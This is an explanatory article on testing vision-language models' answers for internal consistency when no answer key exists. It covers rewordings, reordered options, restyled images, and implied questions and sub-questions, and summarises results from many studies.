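# Consistency testing of visual question answers when no ground truth is available

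## What does it mean to test visual answers without an answer key?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image, such as how many people are in a photograph, what a road sign says, or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Most systems that do this today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers usually test such a model on questions with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and count how many it gets right. Consistency testing is for cases where nobody at hand knows the answers. The tester gives the model several related questions or images and looks for answers that cannot all be true.

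Making an answer key for images takes work even in easy cases. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and collected about ten million answers to some 760,000 questions. They asked ten people each question because people disagree. One writes "white" where another writes "tan" or "off-white", and some say yes where others say no. A model's answer earns min(n/3, 1) points, where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, so it gets full marks if at least three people gave it and a third of a point if only one did. The key is therefore a record of agreement among people who could all see the image and needed no special training to understand it.

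Those conditions are often not met. Underwater images are scarce and expensive to label, so *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses tests that need no labels. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that hand labelling does not scale to the number and variety of inputs that deployed systems receive. A blind person who asks a phone what is in front of them cannot check the reply by looking.

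Testing is harder when the model may be better at the task than the people who check it. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave nine models image questions from the Polish examination for medical specialists and scored the answers against the official key. On the questions for which they had human responses, GPT-5.6 scored 77.8% and the human examinees 70.1%; every other model scored below the humans. A hospital that used the same model on new patients would have no such key, and the overseer, the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept an answer, might know less than the model does. In medicine, models do not yet generally outperform the people who would check them. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a reader study by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), two radiologists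 scored 86% and 82% on 200 chest X-ray cases, while the open-weight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

### What a contradiction proves

A bar chart has two bars, 20 for the north of a country and 30 for the south. An overseer who cannot see the chart asks a model for the value of each bar and for the total, and the model answers 20, 30 and 40. Because 20 and 30 add up to 50, the overseer knows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one or whether only one is. *Perception Matters* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of inconsistency in a VQA model, which counted 2 fences and 3 sheep in a photograph but 4 fences and sheep together.

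Now suppose the model misreads the axis and doubles every height, so it answers 40, 60 and 100. All three answers are wrong, but the first two still add up to the third, and the answers stay the same however the overseer words the questions.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the reasoning in general form. Let P be a relation among inputs and Q a relation among answers, such that whenever inputs x₁, …, xₙ satisfy P, their true answers y₁, …, yₙ must satisfy Q. A model f is consistent with respect to this pair if

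P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the inputs satisfy P and the model's answers violate Q, at least one f(xᵢ) differs from the true yᵢ, because a full set of true answers would have satisfied Q. But many sets of false answers also satisfy Q, as in the doubled chart. Contradictions can therefore give a lower bound on the number of errors, but finding none doesn't limit how many there could be.

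P and Q can be much easier for an overseer to check than the answers. Fluri and colleagues tested this idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), and in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.5 when the researchers rotated the board. A novice who could not find the best move can still see that the engine is wrong about at least one of the two boards.

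These tests assume that the required relation between the two inputs really holds, but sometimes it does not. Rewording a question can change its meaning, and restyling an image can remove the detail that the question is about. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) had people check samples of the automatically generated test material, and 93% of the reworded questions and 86% of the restyled images had kept their meaning. For text-only models, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) checked 937 reported violations by hand in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* and found that only about 60% were real faults. A violation reported by an automatic test is therefore good evidence of an error, but it isn't proof until someone confirms that the relation holds. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues chose rules without exceptions, accepting that they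 would find fewer faults.

Different answers don't always contradict each other, either. "Bicycle" and "mountain bike" can both be true of the same object. Chou and colleagues use a strict definition, in which a consistent model gives semantically similar responses to semantically similar queries. A looser definition requires only that the answers can all be true together. It fits the logic above better, but the tester has to judge when two phrases are compatible.

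### The origin in software testing

Software engineers faced the same problem long before vision-language models existed. A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed deriving new test cases from old ones and checking the outputs against each other. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if roads run both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a, so the tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped, and any difference between the two distances reveals a bug.

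Chen and colleagues explained that this should work because a faulty program will most likely go wrong in a different way on the return journey. A bug that added ten to every distance would still pass the test. They also noted that the relation does not always hold in a network with one-way roads, where the two distances may correctly differ. Both points apply to images. Mirroring a photograph should not change the number of dogs, but it changes which dog is on the left.

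Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. In a survey of 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, Zheng and colleagues, including Chen, describe it as a necessary condition of correctness, so a program that violates it has a fault whatever the right output was. Yuan and colleagues, again including Chen, applied the method to VQA in a system called MetaVQA. It uses an object detector to write simple questions about an image, changes the question or the image, and compares the answers. They report that it found over 4.9 million failures across ten models, including recent winners of the main VQA competition, without anyone labelling an answer.

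A test called "metamorphic" may still need an answer key. *MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies metamorphic relations to current vision-language models and presents its framework as independent of ground truth. However, a model passes only if its answers to the original and all the altered inputs match the known correct answer, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail. This is a sensible robustness test for a labelled dataset, but an overseer without labels could not run it.

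### Consistent, correct, grounded

Overseers want a model's answers to be correct, grounded and consistent, but answers can have any one of these properties without the others. An answer is correct if it matches the ground truth, and grounded if it depends on what the image shows. A set of answers is consistent if they can all be true together.

The model's answers about the doubled bar chart are consistent and grounded but wrong. They depend on the bars and would change if someone redrew them. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) discusses misreadings of this kind, such as scaling every value by a constant, which the model repeats whatever the chart's colours or fonts.

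A model can also answer correctly while ignoring the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, said Yes to every chest X-ray question it answered. Always answering Yes scores 100% on one part of their question set, which has 452 cases where the finding named in the question is always present. It scores 46% on another part, where Yes is correct for 650 of 1,400 questions. Someone who saw only the 452 cases would find the answers correct and perfectly stable, but couldn't tell from them whether the model could read an X-ray.

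A model may also read a bar correctly when the question is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another way. Its first answer is correct and may well be grounded, but the two answers are inconsistent. An overseer who sees both knows not to rely on the model for this question, but does not know that the first answer was correct.

### Four kinds of test, and two kinds of change

The tests differ in what they compare with the original answer. One kind rewords the question. Xu and colleagues ask what a cat is wearing and then what it is dressed in, and the answer should stay the same. Another kind asks an implied question, whose answer follows from the first answer, or a simpler sub-question on which the first answer depends. Microsoft's *vqa introspect* gives the example of a model that correctly judges whether a banana is ripe enough to eat and then fails on a basic question about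 what is visible. A tester can also alter the image in a way that should not affect the answer, by dimming it or turning it a few degrees, or ask the model to describe the image and compare the description with the answer. For example, a model that describes an empty street should not count three cars in it.

Checks of each kind can also differ in whether the correct answer should change when the input does. In an invariance check, it stays the same, as when the tester substitutes a synonym or dims the photograph. In an equivariance check, the tester changes the input so that the correct answer must change in a known way. For example, if a model answers yes to "Is there any giraffe?", it must answer no to "Is there no giraffe?" If the tester doubles every value behind a chart and redraws it, the model's reading of each bar must double. Neither check needs ground truth, because the tester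 knows how the edit affects the correct answer without knowing the answer itself.

A model can do well on checks that its answer stays the same and still fail checks that its answer changes correctly. Yuan and colleagues covered one object in a photograph with a white patch and asked the model to count something else, so the count should stay the same. VisualBERT, an early vision-language model, failed only 0.30% of these invariance checks, the second-lowest rate of the ten models. When they instead covered one of the objects being counted, so that the count should fall by exactly one, VisualBERT failed 99.56% of the time. It had been answering "0" to most counting questions, and repeating that answer after an object was covered passed the first check but failed the second.

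### From contradictions to scores

To compare models or rank answers by how far to trust them, researchers score the test results. The flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one meaning-preserving variant changes the answer. The agreement score is the share of variants of one question on which the model gives its most common answer. A model that says "left" to nine wordings and "right" to a tenth has an agreement score of 0.9 on that question, and the question counts toward the flip rate. Adding variants can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so two flip rates are comparable only if the tests used about the same number of variants per question.

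*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), an earlier paper by Khanbayov and Kurban, pictures the model's answers to all the variants as a bar chart, with one bar for each distinct answer. Agreement is the height of the tallest bar, which doesn't show whether that bar's answer is correct.

How well the agreement score predicts correctness is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers have agreement scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.5. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Khanbayov and Kurban tested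 Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 900 chart questions. They measured an AUROC of 0.788 for agreement across redrawings of the same chart, and 0.906 when they combined agreement with an equivariance score.

Computing an AUROC requires correct labels, so researchers measure it on labeled data. An overseer who uses the consistency score on other data is assuming that the score relates to correctness in the same way there. AUROC also measures how well the score ranks answers and does not provide a threshold for accepting or refusing them.

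Abstention means declining to answer when unsure. A model may abstain on its own. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B declined 1,599 times, usually noting that there was no chest in the picture. The overseer may also impose abstention by discarding every answer whose agreement score falls below some threshold. A higher threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the accepted answers, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. Accepted answers can still be wrong. In the chart experiment, 97 of the 900 answers had agreement of at least 0.75 across the redrawings but were incorrect.

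Abstention also makes contradictions harder to count. A model that declines one of two questions has not contradicted itself, so testers have to decide whether a refusal after an answer counts as a change. In the chest X-ray study, this decision moved the share of changed answers by at most 1.5 percentage points. But a model that declined more often on altered inputs could look much more consistent if refusals were not counted as changes.

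## Does the answer stay the same when the question is reworded?

Rewording the question is the easiest invariance check to run, because the image stays the same and anyone who knows the language can write the variants. Suppose an overseer wants to test a model's answer to "What colour is the van?" They write several variants, or have a language model write them, and discard any that change the meaning, such as "What colour is the vehicle?", which could also refer to a car behind the van. They then put the original question and each remaining variant to the model in separate conversations, so that it can't copy an earlier answer. With three variants, the answers might be "white", "The van is white", "silver" and "white". The overseer counts "The van is white" as the same answer as "white", so three of the four answers agree and the agreement score is 0.75. Because one answer differs, the question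 also counts toward the flip rate.

Deciding which reworded questions to discard and which answers match takes judgement, and a mistake in either can lead to a false contradiction or hide a real one.

### VQA-Rephrasings and its consensus score

*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, the first dataset for this test. It contains 40,504 questions from a standard VQA dataset, each about a different image, with three human-written rewordings of each question. The writers saw the question and its correct answer but not the image. In a second round, annotators compared each rewording with the original and flagged it if it was ungrammatical or could have a different answer. They flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (about 1%), which writers then replaced.

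The researchers scored models with a consensus score, which requires the answers to be correct as well as stable. For a group of n questions with the same meaning,

CS(k) = (number of sets of k questions that the model answers entirely correctly) / (number of sets of k questions in the group).

An answer counts as correct if at least one of the original annotators gave it. If a question has three rewordings, then n = 4, and a model that answers three of the four wordings correctly has a CS(1) of 3/4. Three of the six possible pairs contain only correct answers, so CS(2) is 1/2. One of the four possible triples contains only correct answers, so CS(3) is 1/4. CS(4) is 0 because the model got one wording wrong.

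Shah and colleagues tested four models. Pythia, a version of the system that won the 2018 VQA competition, scored 63.4% at k = 1 and 39.5% at k = 4. The other three models' scores fell by 24 to 26 points between k = 1 and k = 4. If Pythia had answered either all four wordings of each question correctly or all four incorrectly, it would have scored 63.4% at both values of k. If each answer had been right with probability 0.634, independently of the others, it would have scored 16% at k = 4. Its actual score at k = 4 is about halfway between these two figures.

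An overseer without an answer key can't compute the consensus score. A model that calls a green van blue in all four answers has an agreement score of 1 but a consensus score of 0 at every k.

### Rewordings that change the question

Shah and colleagues told their writers which changes to avoid when rewording questions. For "What color are the plastic utensils?", a writer could not drop the word "plastic" or ask whether the utensils are white, which calls for a yes or no. Some of the rewordings in their supplement still change the meaning, so a model could change its answer and be right both times. "Are all the ducks swimming?" became "Are all of the ducks on the water swimming?" If one duck is standing on the bank and the rest are swimming, the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. "Is this a low calorie meal?" became "Is this a healthy meal?", but a bowl of nuts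 may be healthy and high in calories.

Later studies have mostly used language models to write the rewordings. For the MM-R3 benchmark, Chou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three for each question. One original question asked how many organisations do not plan to use social media when screening employees. One rewording also included organisations that do not currently use it, which may be a larger group. Another rewording, which Shah and colleagues' rules would have excluded, began "Can you identify the material", and some models answered "yes".

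The human check found that 7% of 300 sampled rewordings had changed meaning. Chou and colleagues also had a vision-language model, InternVL-26B, judge every rewording, and it rejected 12%. They consider 12% an overestimate because the model makes mistakes, but it can also mistakenly accept bad rewordings. Even 7% matters when a test uses several rewordings per question. If the faults are independent, about a fifth of questions with three rewordings have at least one faulty one (1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20). Not every fault will change the correct answer, but a 20% flip rate on such a test could in principle include no real errors.

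Shah and colleagues' writers also saw the correct answer when they wrote the variants, and Chou and colleagues included it in their instructions to GPT-3.5 for writing theirs. An overseer who doesn't know the answer has to judge from the wording alone whether two questions mean the same thing, and may therefore accept more faulty variants.

### MM-R3: accuracy and consistency can diverge

MM-R3 has three tasks. The rewording task has 3,516 reworded questions about 760 images, many of them infographics. The restyling task uses 1,332 pictures of places, each redrawn in four styles, such as a mosaic or greyscale, and models describe the place in each of the 5,328 redrawn pictures in two sentences. In the third task, models name an object partly hidden by coloured lines or shapes. The researchers masked each of 1,500 photographs in three ways, and the hidden object takes up 10% to 25% of the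 image.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so Chou and colleagues compared their meanings. They used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how similar two lists are. Two answers count as consistent if their similarity is above 0.7, and the consistency metric is the share of pairs that are consistent. An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer. The table gives the consistency and accuracy of the nine models, in per cent.

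| Model | Reworded: accuracy | Reworded: consistency | Restyled: accuracy | Restyled: consistency | Hidden object: accuracy | Hidden object: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 25 | 48 | 13 | 38 | 28 | 82 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 30 | 37 | 9 | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31 | 48 | 10 | 50 | 29 | 68 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 29 | 45 | 13 | 70 | 25 | 39 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36 | 55 | 8 | 23 | 20 | 31 |
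| BLIP-3 | 31 | 48 | 12 | 51 | 28 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 58 | 14 | 53 | 55 | 45 |
| GPT-4V | 50 | 55 | 10 | 53 | 33 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 61 | 16 | 80 | 52 | 49 |

Consistency and accuracy differ most clearly on hidden objects. BLIP-2 was the most consistent model there but named the object correctly only half as often as Gemini, whose answers varied much more. On restyled images, BLIP-2 and MoE-LLaVA were equally accurate, but BLIP-2 was 38% consistent and MoE-LLaVA was 70% consistent. Consistency tracks accuracy more closely on reworded questions, where the four most accurate models are also the four most consistent. People who tried 100 of the hidden-object examples were 95% consistent and 66% accurate.

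Some of this inconsistency is unrelated to the wording, because many models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently when asked twice. A rewording test that doesn't control for this overstates the effect of wording, so Chou and colleagues also asked each original question four times. GPT-4o's consistency was 85% on these repeats and 61% on the rewordings, so rewording accounts for about 24 of the 39 points it lost. BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 ran without randomness and were perfectly consistent on repeats, so their drop to 48% is due entirely to the new wordings.

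Wrong answers can be quite stable too. Among GPT-4o's incorrect answers, 47% of pairs were consistent when the question was reworded and 78% when the image was restyled.

The similarity threshold also causes errors. "Person" and "baseball player" have a similarity score of 0.54, so the test would mark them as inconsistent although both can be true of the same man. Models also often repeated phrases from the question, such as "the masked region is", which made different answers look alike. Chou and colleagues removed such phrases before comparing answers on the hidden-object task.

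### Medical rewordings

*Knowing or Guessing?* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied rewording to medical questions. Its dataset, RoMed, has 144,000 questions about CT and MRI scans, X-rays and pathology slides, made by varying existing questions at the level of words, sentences and meaning. One version of LLaVA-Med got 79.8% of the yes/no questions right in an existing radiology dataset and 63.9% in RoMed's version of it. On open-ended questions, its recall (how much of the reference answer appears in the reply) fell from 54.5% to 35.6%.

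These drops are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. GPT-4o wrote the variants and their answers, then checked whether each variant drew on the same medical knowledge as the original. That is a looser condition than having the same meaning. For example, "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Is the heart of normal size?" draw on the same knowledge but have opposite answers. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from harder questions or faulty reference answers.

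Jiang and colleagues also measure how much a model's results vary within a group of variants, using the mean absolute deviation, (1/N) Σ|xᵢ − μ|, where xᵢ is the result on variant i and μ is the group's average. The deviation can't exceed 50 if results run from 0 to 100, but the paper reports values up to 58.6, so their scale is unclear. A model that gets every variant wrong has a deviation of 0.

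### Small changes that should reverse the answer

A model can pass a rewording test by reacting to a few keywords and ignoring the rest of the question. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a test with eight phrasings of a question about an object's colour. For the three main models, an average of 94% of answers matched the answer to the standard phrasing, and all eight answers agreed in 82% of cases. But when the researchers reversed a question about size to ask which object was smaller, agreement was 48–54%, close to chance.

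In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of change across 22 models. They turned questions such as "Which animal has longer fur?" into instructions, shortened them or lengthened them, none of which should change the answer. They also reversed the questions, for example by asking which animal has shorter fur. Because two random guesses on a two-option question agree half the time, they corrected each score for chance. If s is the raw score and r is the score expected from guessing, the corrected score is (s − r)/(1 − r) when s is above r. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 1.

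Average consistency was 0.78 for instructions, 0.73 for short versions and 0.63 for long ones. It was only 0.35 when the question contained "not", and 0.09 when an opposite such as "shorter" replaced the original word. The models therefore often gave the same answer to a question and its opposite.

### Reordering the answer options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question cannot change its meaning unless an option refers to its position, as "none of the above" does, and the tester knows exactly which answers are the same. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried every order of the options on three small open models. One of their datasets, V*, has 191 questions about high-resolution images, with two or four options each. When LLaVA-1.5 had to reply with a letter, it chose the same option in every order for only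 17% of these questions. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the options themselves, this rose to 61%.

A preference for certain letters or positions explains only part of why answers change when the options are reordered. In one example, the correct answer, Mickey Mouse, remained the second option while the three wrong options were reordered, and LLaVA switched its answer to Bugs Bunny. The model processes text from left to right, so each option's position and the text before it affect how the model represents that option. Cheng and colleagues modified LLaVA so that reordering the options changed neither the position it assigned to each option nor the earlier text it used to represent that option. On 75 of the questions, the share with a stable answer rose from 49% to 96%, but average accuracy fell from 39% to 32%.

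Their figures also show how often a stable answer was wrong. Without letters, LLaVA gave the same answer in every order for 61% of the V* questions and the correct answer in every order for 28%, so more than half of its fully stable answers were wrong. The share was 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 41% for InternVL3.5-4B.

Stable answers are much more reliable when the questions are easy for the model. Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026), in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, tested a larger LLaVA model on school science questions of the kind it had trained on. Its accuracy was 96% on questions where reordering the answer options didn't change its answer, and 51% on the others. They also tried five hand-checked rewordings of each question, and the model kept its original answer 87% of the time, compared with 89% when they reordered the options.

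In mammography, the order of the options affected models' answers far more than the wording of the question did. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording left most answers unchanged, while shuffling the options changed 40–99% of them, mostly from one wrong answer to another. The 99% figure comes from a Qwen model that mostly switched to a "none of the above" or filler option that appeared only in the altered version, so the order alone doesn't explain that figure.

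Even the layout of a prompt can affect a model's performance. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that three models did worse when the question came before the image than when it came after. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, wrote the same options in 48 formats, varying the labels, brackets and separators while controlling for the order of the options. On one dataset, changing the format moved a model from sixth to first among seven.

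### Are newer models more stable?

Tests of this kind lag behind the models. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 study used small models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models Rosenthal and colleagues tested are smaller versions of GPT-5.2. The accuracy of GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across the 48 formats, so at least 4% of its answers must have changed between the worst and best formats. The real figure could be much higher, because answers that changed from wrong to right offset those that changed from right to wrong in an accuracy score.

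Changes in individual answers can cancel out, leaving accuracy about the same. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on law-school admission questions without images and found that shuffling the options made no significant difference to any model's accuracy, yet small models changed 25–30% of their answers. Leading models of 2025 changed between 0.5% and 6.2%, which suggests that stronger models are more stable, at least on text. On medical images, *PSF-Med* (2026) found that rewording the question changed 19% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 23% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, but these figures cover only the 500 questions where models' answers had changed most often.

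## Do the answers to implied questions and sub-questions fit together?

A model may give the same answer to every wording of a question and still contradict that answer when asked a related question. If it answers "one" when asked how many birds are in a photograph, it should also answer "yes" when asked whether there are any birds and "no" when asked whether there are two. Testers look for such contradictions by asking implied questions and sub-questions. For both, they have to know which answers can be true together.

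### How two answers can be related

*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) turns each question and its answer into a statement. "Is it winter?" and "yes" become "It is winter", which is true of some images and false of others. Statement A is a sufficient condition for B if B is true whenever A is, and a necessary condition for B if B can't be true unless A is. A and B are equivalent if each is sufficient for the other, and mutually exclusive if they can't both be true.

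| Relation | A | B | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is sufficient for B | The horse is white | The horse is not brown | A true, B false |
| A is necessary for B | There are birds in the picture | There is exactly one bird | A false, B true |
| A and B are equivalent | The pizza is vegetarian | The pizza has no meat on it | One true, the other false |
| A and B are mutually exclusive | This room is a bathroom | This room is a kitchen | Both true |

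Only the combinations in the last column prove that an answer is wrong. If a model answers that a horse is neither white nor brown, it may be right, because the horse may be black. Similarly, a room can be neither a bathroom nor a kitchen. Many pairs of statements have no logical relation, such as "it is night" and "there is a bench in the picture".

The relation can also depend on how people use words. A pizza with anchovies isn't vegetarian, but someone who doesn't count fish as meat would say it has no meat on it. For that person, "vegetarian" and "has no meat on it" aren't equivalent, so a model that denies the first and affirms the second may be right both times.

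### Questions implied by an answer

*Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) describes a program that derives yes/no questions from a question and its answer. From "How many birds?" and "1", it can produce "Is there 1 bird?" (an equivalent statement), "Are there any birds?" (a necessary condition) and "Are there 2 birds?" (a mutually exclusive statement). The program analyses the question's grammar and uses a dictionary of related words to find alternatives, such as "kitchen" for "bathroom". It produced implied questions for 67.3% of a standard VQA dataset.

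To check that the implied answers follow from the original ones, the researchers showed crowd workers 100 original questions with their answers but without the images, and asked them the implied questions. Workers could decline if they didn't have enough information. They answered 99% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. When the researchers asked other questions about the same images, workers answered only 13%.

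Ribeiro and colleagues tested three VQA models on questions implied by answers that the models had got right. Each model averaged between 72% and 75% correct. They did best on necessary conditions (87–92%) and worst on mutually exclusive statements (42–50%). After correctly counting n objects, the models correctly denied that there were n + 1 only 22–35% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

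The researchers think the models had learned to give numbers as answers but not to reason about numbers in questions, because 12.3% of answers in the dataset contained a number and only 0.3% of questions did. A tendency to answer yes could also explain much of the pattern. The right answer is yes for equivalent statements and necessary conditions, and no for mutually exclusive statements, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% on the first two kinds of question and 0% on the third.

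Implied questions written by people give similar results. In *IQ-VQA*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020) collected 30,963 of them and found that three models answered 67–71% of the implied questions correctly when they had answered the original question correctly. In one example, a model correctly counts one sailboat, then answers that there isn't one sailboat, that there are two, and that there aren't any.

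Goel and colleagues define an implied question as one that can be answered from the original question and answer alone, without the image. An overseer who can't see or interpret the image can therefore still tell which answers contradict each other. Both studies started from correct answers, so by design they leave out contradictions that follow a wrong answer. An overseer could find these too by starting from whatever answer the model gives. If the model says there are three birds, the overseer can ask it "Are there 3 birds?" If it says "no", one of its two answers is wrong, whether or not three is the right number.

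### Larger sets of related questions

In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions from detailed lists of the objects in each image, their properties and their positions, instead of deriving implied questions from existing ones. They stored each question as a series of steps. For example, "What color is the apple on the white table?" is stored as four steps: select the tables, keep the white one, find the apple on it and report its colour. Software can then work out which other questions an answer settles. For instance, if there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, the plate must be to the right of the apple.

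Let Q be the set of questions that a model answers correctly, and E(q) the set of questions whose answers follow from the correct answer to q. The model's consistency score is

consistency = (1/|Q|) Σ accuracy on E(q), summed over every q in Q.

The best model scored 81.6% for consistency, and people scored 98.4%. A model that received the questions without the images scored 68.7%, although it answered only 41.1% of all questions correctly. A model can therefore score fairly high using only the wording of the questions and general knowledge. Scores for different models are also hard to compare, because each model is tested only on follow-ups to questions it answered correctly. A weak model may be tested mostly on follow-ups to easy questions.

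Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, added questions that are related by common sense. For example, a model that answers that a pizza is vegetarian should also answer that it has no pepperoni. A program would need information about pepperoni to generate the second question. In their dataset, ConVQA, a program generated the logical sets of questions from rules, and people wrote the common-sense sets. A leading model of the time answered every question correctly in 36% of the logical sets and 26% of the common-sense sets. Ray and colleagues call this "perfect consistency", but it requires every answer to be right. A model that answered that a small child was large, and not small, would be consistent but get no credit for that set.

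Testers can also build new questions by combining old ones. *VQA-LOL* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Is the man not wearing shoes and is there beer?", which a VQA system answered wrongly. The system's answers to the two simple questions determine the consistent answer to the combined one, so testers can check it without an answer key. They can also make many such questions from a few simple ones. But the wording soon becomes unnatural, and the model may fail only because it misread the sentence.

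### The SQuINTing study

Implied questions mostly rephrase the original answer. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, asked instead whether a model that answers a hard question correctly also gets the relevant visible details right. They separated perception questions, which need only what is visible, such as an object's colour or position, the text on a sign or the number of people, from reasoning questions, which also need logic or knowledge about the world.

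"Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" is a reasoning question, and "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" is a perception question that bears on it. In the earlier example, the model answers the first correctly but answers "green" to the second, although the bananas are yellow. Perception questions are not necessarily easier than reasoning questions. For example, counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square object is arguably harder than judging whether a banana is ripe.

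To find reasoning questions, the researchers started with a standard VQA dataset and removed questions whose wording marked them as perception questions. For 89% of the remaining questions, at least two out of three crowd workers agreed that the question needed reasoning. The researchers also dropped questions on which people disagreed too much about the answer. They trained workers to write sub-questions, and of the 540 who passed a first test, they kept the 144 whose trial work was best. For each reasoning question, three of these workers wrote sub-questions and answers. The resulting dataset, VQA-introspect, has about 238,000 sub-questions for some 77,000 reasoning questions.

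At least two out of three workers judged 87.8% of the sub-questions to be perception questions. The researchers also tested whether the sub-questions contained enough information to answer the main question. Workers who saw the sub-questions and their answers, but not the image, answered 89.3% of the main questions correctly, compared with 52% for workers who saw neither the sub-questions nor the image. The researchers did not check whether each sub-question was necessary, because workers would have had to think of every other way to reach the answer.

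The main test used Pythia, the VQA system whose answers also varied when Shah and colleagues reworded questions. The table shows how often Pythia was right about the main question and about a sub-question.

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05% | 19.73% |
| Main question wrong | 17.40% | 12.83% |

When Pythia answered the main question correctly, it got the sub-question wrong in 28.14% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or 28.27% when calculated from the table. In 9.02% of cases, it got the main question right and every sub-question wrong.

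Selvaraju and colleagues think that a model that gets the main question right but a sub-question wrong most likely guessed or used a shortcut, such as the most common answer to questions of that type. They also give innocent explanations, that the model judged the banana by its black spots instead of its colour, or that it used the colour correctly but failed to connect it with the word "yellow". They are more confident about the reverse case, where the model gets a sub-question right but the main question wrong, which they call a clear reasoning failure. But their check showed only that all the sub-questions together usually contain enough information to answer the main question, so a model that gets one of them right may still get a more important one wrong.

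### What remains without labels

Every number in the SQuINTing study depends on an answer key that shows which main answers and sub-answers were right. An overseer without a key sees only the two answers and has to decide whether they are consistent.

A model's answers to related questions sometimes clearly conflict. If it answers that the bananas in an image are "ripe" and also "green", the overseer has reason to doubt at least one answer, because most bananas are no longer green when ripe. But if the bananas were ripe and yellow and the model had answered "not ripe" and "green", both answers would have been wrong even though they were consistent with each other.

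In other cases the model is wrong about a sub-question without contradicting itself. For a photograph of a giraffe, VQA-introspect pairs the question "Is the grass shorter than 3 inches?" with one about whether the giraffe is at a zoo. Short grass may suggest a zoo, but zoos can have long grass. A model that correctly said "zoo" and wrongly said that the grass was longer would count towards the 28%, even though the two answers are compatible. The 28% is therefore not the share of answers that an overseer without labels could have caught.

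Tascon-Morales and colleagues labelled 2,000 pairs of yes/no questions from VQA-introspect by hand to measure how often such pairs are logically related. The implication ran in one direction only in 60% of the pairs, and only in the opposite direction in 11%. The two statements were equivalent in 17% and unrelated in 12%. A test that assumes the same relation for every pair will therefore report some false contradictions and miss some real ones.

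Even these labels require judgement. One example in the supplement by Tascon-Morales and colleagues pairs "Is this animal in captivity?" with "Is there a fence behind the zebra?" A fence is good evidence of captivity, but neither answer strictly implies the other, because a fence may also run along the edge of a nature reserve and a captive zebra may stand in front of a wall.

The consistency score that Tascon-Morales and colleagues use also needs an answer key. It uses statements made from the correct answers, and counts an inconsistency when the model accepts one statement but rejects another that follows from it. Suppose the horse is white, and the model says that it is black and also that it is brown. The score doesn't count this contradiction because the model never said "white", though an overseer who compared the two answers directly would notice it.

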